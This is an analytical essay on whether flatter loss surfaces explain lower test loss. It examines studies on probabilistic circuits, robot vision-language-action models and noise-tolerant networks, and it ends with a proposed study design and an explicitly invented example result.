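In Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, the penalty acts on the curvature itself. A probabilistic circuit computes the probability of a data point by combining simple distributions through layers of weighted sums and products. If only one weight θ changes, the probability is a straight line, P = aθ + b. The loss, −ln P, then has a slope of −a/P and a second derivative of a²/P², which is the slope squared. Adding this up over all the weights gives the trace of the Hessian for one example:

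trace = Σ (slope along each weight)²

Suresh and colleagues can therefore compute the trace exactly from first derivatives, and they add it to the training loss as a penalty. The circuits also suit this penalty because the weights entering each sum must add up to 1, so one layer cannot be scaled up and the next one down, as is possible in a ReLU network.

The paper's main plot compares a circuit trained with the penalty and one trained without it, on a dataset with two variables. It shows the loss along a line and over a plane, together with the 15 largest Hessian eigenvalues. The penalised circuit has a wider basin and smaller eigenvalues, and an appendix shows the same contrast for two more datasets. Random directions suit this comparison because the average curvature along them depends on the Hessian's trace, which the penalty lowers.

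The scaling is less clear, because the main text describes filter normalisation while the appendix describes random directions of length 1. A random step also generally means that the weights no longer add up to 1. Unless the plotting code rescales them at each point, part of the surface shows the loss of functions that are not probability distributions.

These plots, and especially the eigenvalues, are reasonable evidence that the penalty lowers curvature. Suresh and colleagues also write that avoiding sharp valleys "in turn delivers stronger generalization". Their tables, which average five runs, provide a test of this second claim. The table below covers 20 real datasets, with circuits trained on different shares of the data. A negative figure means the test loss rose.

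| Share of training data | Average fall in sharpness | Average fall in test loss | Datasets where sharpness fell | Datasets where test loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 19 | 19 |
| 5% | 15.3% | 2.2% | 17 | 11 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 19 | 7 |
| 50% | 5.6% | −0.5% | 19 | 0 |
| 100% | 4.0% | −0.3% | 18 | 0 |

With half the data or more, the penalty flattened the loss surface of nearly every circuit but didn't improve the test loss of any. The increases in test loss were small, and Suresh and colleagues reasonably attribute them to a lack of overfitting for the penalty to correct. On a dataset of film ratings, by contrast, with 5% of the data, the test loss fell by 12% while sharpness rose by 3%.

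### Why lower curvature does not explain a lower test loss

A penalty can lower curvature only by changing the weights, which also changes the predictions. The test loss may fall because of the new predictions, regardless of the curvature. We therefore can't tell from a plot showing lower curvature whether the lower curvature reduced the test loss.

In the circuits, there is a plausible alternative explanation. For the real datasets, Suresh and colleagues trained with expectation–maximisation, which estimates how often the data use each branch of a sum and sets the weights in proportion to those counts. Their penalty, with strength μ, replaces each count F with

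(F + √(F² + 4μF)) / 2

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose a sum has three branches with counts of 100, 1 and 0.01, and μ is 1.

| Original count | Adjusted count | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.99 | 0.9900 | 0.9832 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.0099 | 0.0158 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The smallest weight becomes about ten times larger. Statisticians have long used a similar correction, called smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count so that a model does not give rare events almost no probability. Smoothing helps most when a small sample misses many rare cases, and it can hurt slightly when data are plentiful. The real datasets show this pattern. Raising the small weights also lowers the trace, so smoothing could produce both the flatter surface and the lower test loss.

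Geometry may still contribute to the improvement. To test this, Suresh and colleagues could compare their penalty with ordinary smoothing, adjusted to give the same test loss. If the two methods left very different amounts of curvature, curvature would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

### Flatness as an explanation in robotics

*Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang and Bisk, 2026) relies on sharpness scores instead of loss-surface plots. The models take camera images and a written instruction, and output a robot's movements. After fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, a model may ignore new instructions. For example, a model that has learned to pick up the cream cheese in a certain scene may still do so when told to pick up the butter.

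The model π0.5 was fine-tuned on 40 simulated tasks and tested with new instructions in familiar scenes. Sharpness here is a worst-case score similar to the one Keskar and colleagues used. Each of the last three columns gives success rates on one set of tests.

| Training, all with the same learning-rate schedule | Sharpness | LIBERO-PRO | LangGap | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further regularisation | 0.022 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 48.5% |
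| Weight decay | 0.021 | 37.7% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
| Weight averaging (SWA) | 0.015 | 34.6% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| SAM | 0.010 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| SAM and weight averaging | 0.012 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |

The two methods with SAM gave the lowest sharpness and the highest success rates, which fits Zhang and Bisk's hypothesis that a flatter model follows instructions better. But weight averaging alone lowered sharpness by about a third, and success fell on two of the three tests. Adding weight averaging to SAM raised success on all three tests and slightly increased sharpness.

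The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Zhang and Bisk report gains of 16.0, 13.7 and 28.7 percentage points over the default model. SAM added 6.6, 2.3 and 2.9 points compared with the model in the first row, which has the same learning-rate schedule. Testing each task 50 times reduces chance variation in the testing, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

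The paper's most informative experiment applied SAM to one part of the model at a time. The action head, which produces the movements, was the sharpest part of the default model, with a sharpness score of 0.015. Applying SAM only to the language part raised the action head's score to 0.022, and applying it only to the vision part raised it to 0.018. Applying SAM to the action head itself lowered the score. Success on LIBERO-PRO was about 37% in all three cases, which was better than the default model, so the curvature of the sharpest part didn't determine how well the model followed instructions.

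Zhang and Bisk interpret this as evidence that the whole model needs to be flat, and they find that SAM works best when applied everywhere. But SAM may also help for reasons other than flatness, so these comparisons can't support their claim that sharpness is a significant, though not the sole, cause of the problem. They also measure success on new instructions, not test loss on data like the training set.

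### Training and test surfaces side by side

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to want flat minima. Some energy-efficient chips store weights as physical quantities that are never quite exact, so their networks must tolerate errors in the weights. The paper compares SAM with random-weight perturbation, which adds random noise to the weights before computing each update.

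In one study, researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 and used filter normalisation to plot the training and test loss surfaces of six of them. More training noise gave visibly flatter basins on both surfaces. But the network trained with noise of 0.05 had a flatter training basin than any of the three networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), while two of those SAM networks had flatter test basins than it did. The training surfaces alone would therefore have misled a reader about which of these networks had flatter test basins.

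The test accuracies are averages over three trained networks, with ten samples of noise for each where noise applies.

| Training method | Exact weights | Test noise of 0.02 | Test noise of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 47.1% |
| Training noise of 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Training noise of 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 61.4% |
| SAM, radius 0.2 | 81.2% | 78.7% | 53.6% |

Training with noise worked as intended, and the network trained with the most noise tolerated large weight errors best. But it was also the least accurate of the four when its weights were exact. Tolerance of weight errors and accuracy on new images are separate goals, and a flat basin is better evidence of tolerance.

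Jacobson and colleagues use their plots to illustrate results that they also measured numerically, and they report the mismatch between the training and test loss surfaces. They found that in later epochs, sharpness on the test set could rise while sharpness on the training set fell. They took their networks from the epochs with the highest noisy test accuracy, so the test basins may look flatter than they would have at the end of training.

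### A comparison that would carry weight

To argue that a regulariser lowers test loss by flattening the loss surface, a study would need to rule out the other explanations. The table lists what such a study should include.

| What to include | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| About ten matched seeds | A difference caused by the starting weights or data order |
| Several random directions and the top Hessian eigenvectors | An unlucky direction, or steep directions that an average hides |
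| Training and test loss on shared axes | A basin that is flat only on the training data |
| The norm of the weights | A basin that looks wide only because the weights are large |
| Training loss at the centre of each plot | A difference in how far training has gone |
| Sharpness with and without logit normalisation | A difference in overall confidence |
| A control that changes sharpness without the regulariser | The assumption that lower sharpness is enough to lower test loss |

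If a regulariser had no effect, three matched pairs would all favour it by chance one time in eight, and ten pairs would all favour it one time in 1,024. Mason-Williams and colleagues already use ten such pairs and argue that sharpness measures give more consistent results than plots. Adding logit normalisation and test loss to their design would cover much of the rest of the list.

Researchers should also measure every network on the same unaugmented examples and leave any penalty out of the plotted loss.

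Choosing the control takes the most thought. One option is to train the baseline with SAM and adjust the radius until the baseline is as sharp as the regularised network. SAM may affect test loss in other ways, so a second control, such as a baseline trained with a larger learning rate, would make the result more convincing.

### An invented result

Suppose a study follows this design with ten matched seeds and gets the averages below. Large noise here means random noise that changes each weight by about half its size.

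| | Baseline | With the regulariser | Baseline with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Rise in training loss under large noise | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same rise with logit normalisation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Training loss | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Norm of the weights | 60 | 40 | 58 |
| Test loss after temperature scaling | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
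| Test error | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.0% |

A paper that reported only the first two rows for the baseline and the regulariser would seem to make a persuasive case for the regulariser. With the regulariser, the rise in loss under noise is halved, so the basin looks wider in a plot, and the test loss falls by almost half.

The other rows contradict that explanation. The largest eigenvalue is three times higher with the regulariser, so the surface is sharper close to the trained weights and flatter only over large steps. The training loss is ten times higher, which suggests that the regularised network is less confident. Normalising the logits removes the whole difference under large noise, so the wider basin also reflects the difference in confidence.

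Temperature scaling then shrinks the gap in test loss from 0.27 to 0.01. If the standard error of the paired difference is also 0.01, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The SAM control made the basin just as wide, and even wider after logit normalisation, but barely changed the test loss. The regulariser is still useful because it lowers the test loss without a separate calibration step, but it does so by limiting confidence.

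A few different numbers would support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the test loss after temperature scaling were 0.25 with the regulariser and 0.26 with SAM, and the rise with logit normalisation were 0.3 for both. Two quite different treatments would then have flattened the surface and improved the predictions by similar amounts. Overall confidence could not explain this result, so flatness would be a serious candidate for the cause. The case for flatness would weaken again if a larger learning rate produced the same sharpness but left the scaled test loss at 0.31.
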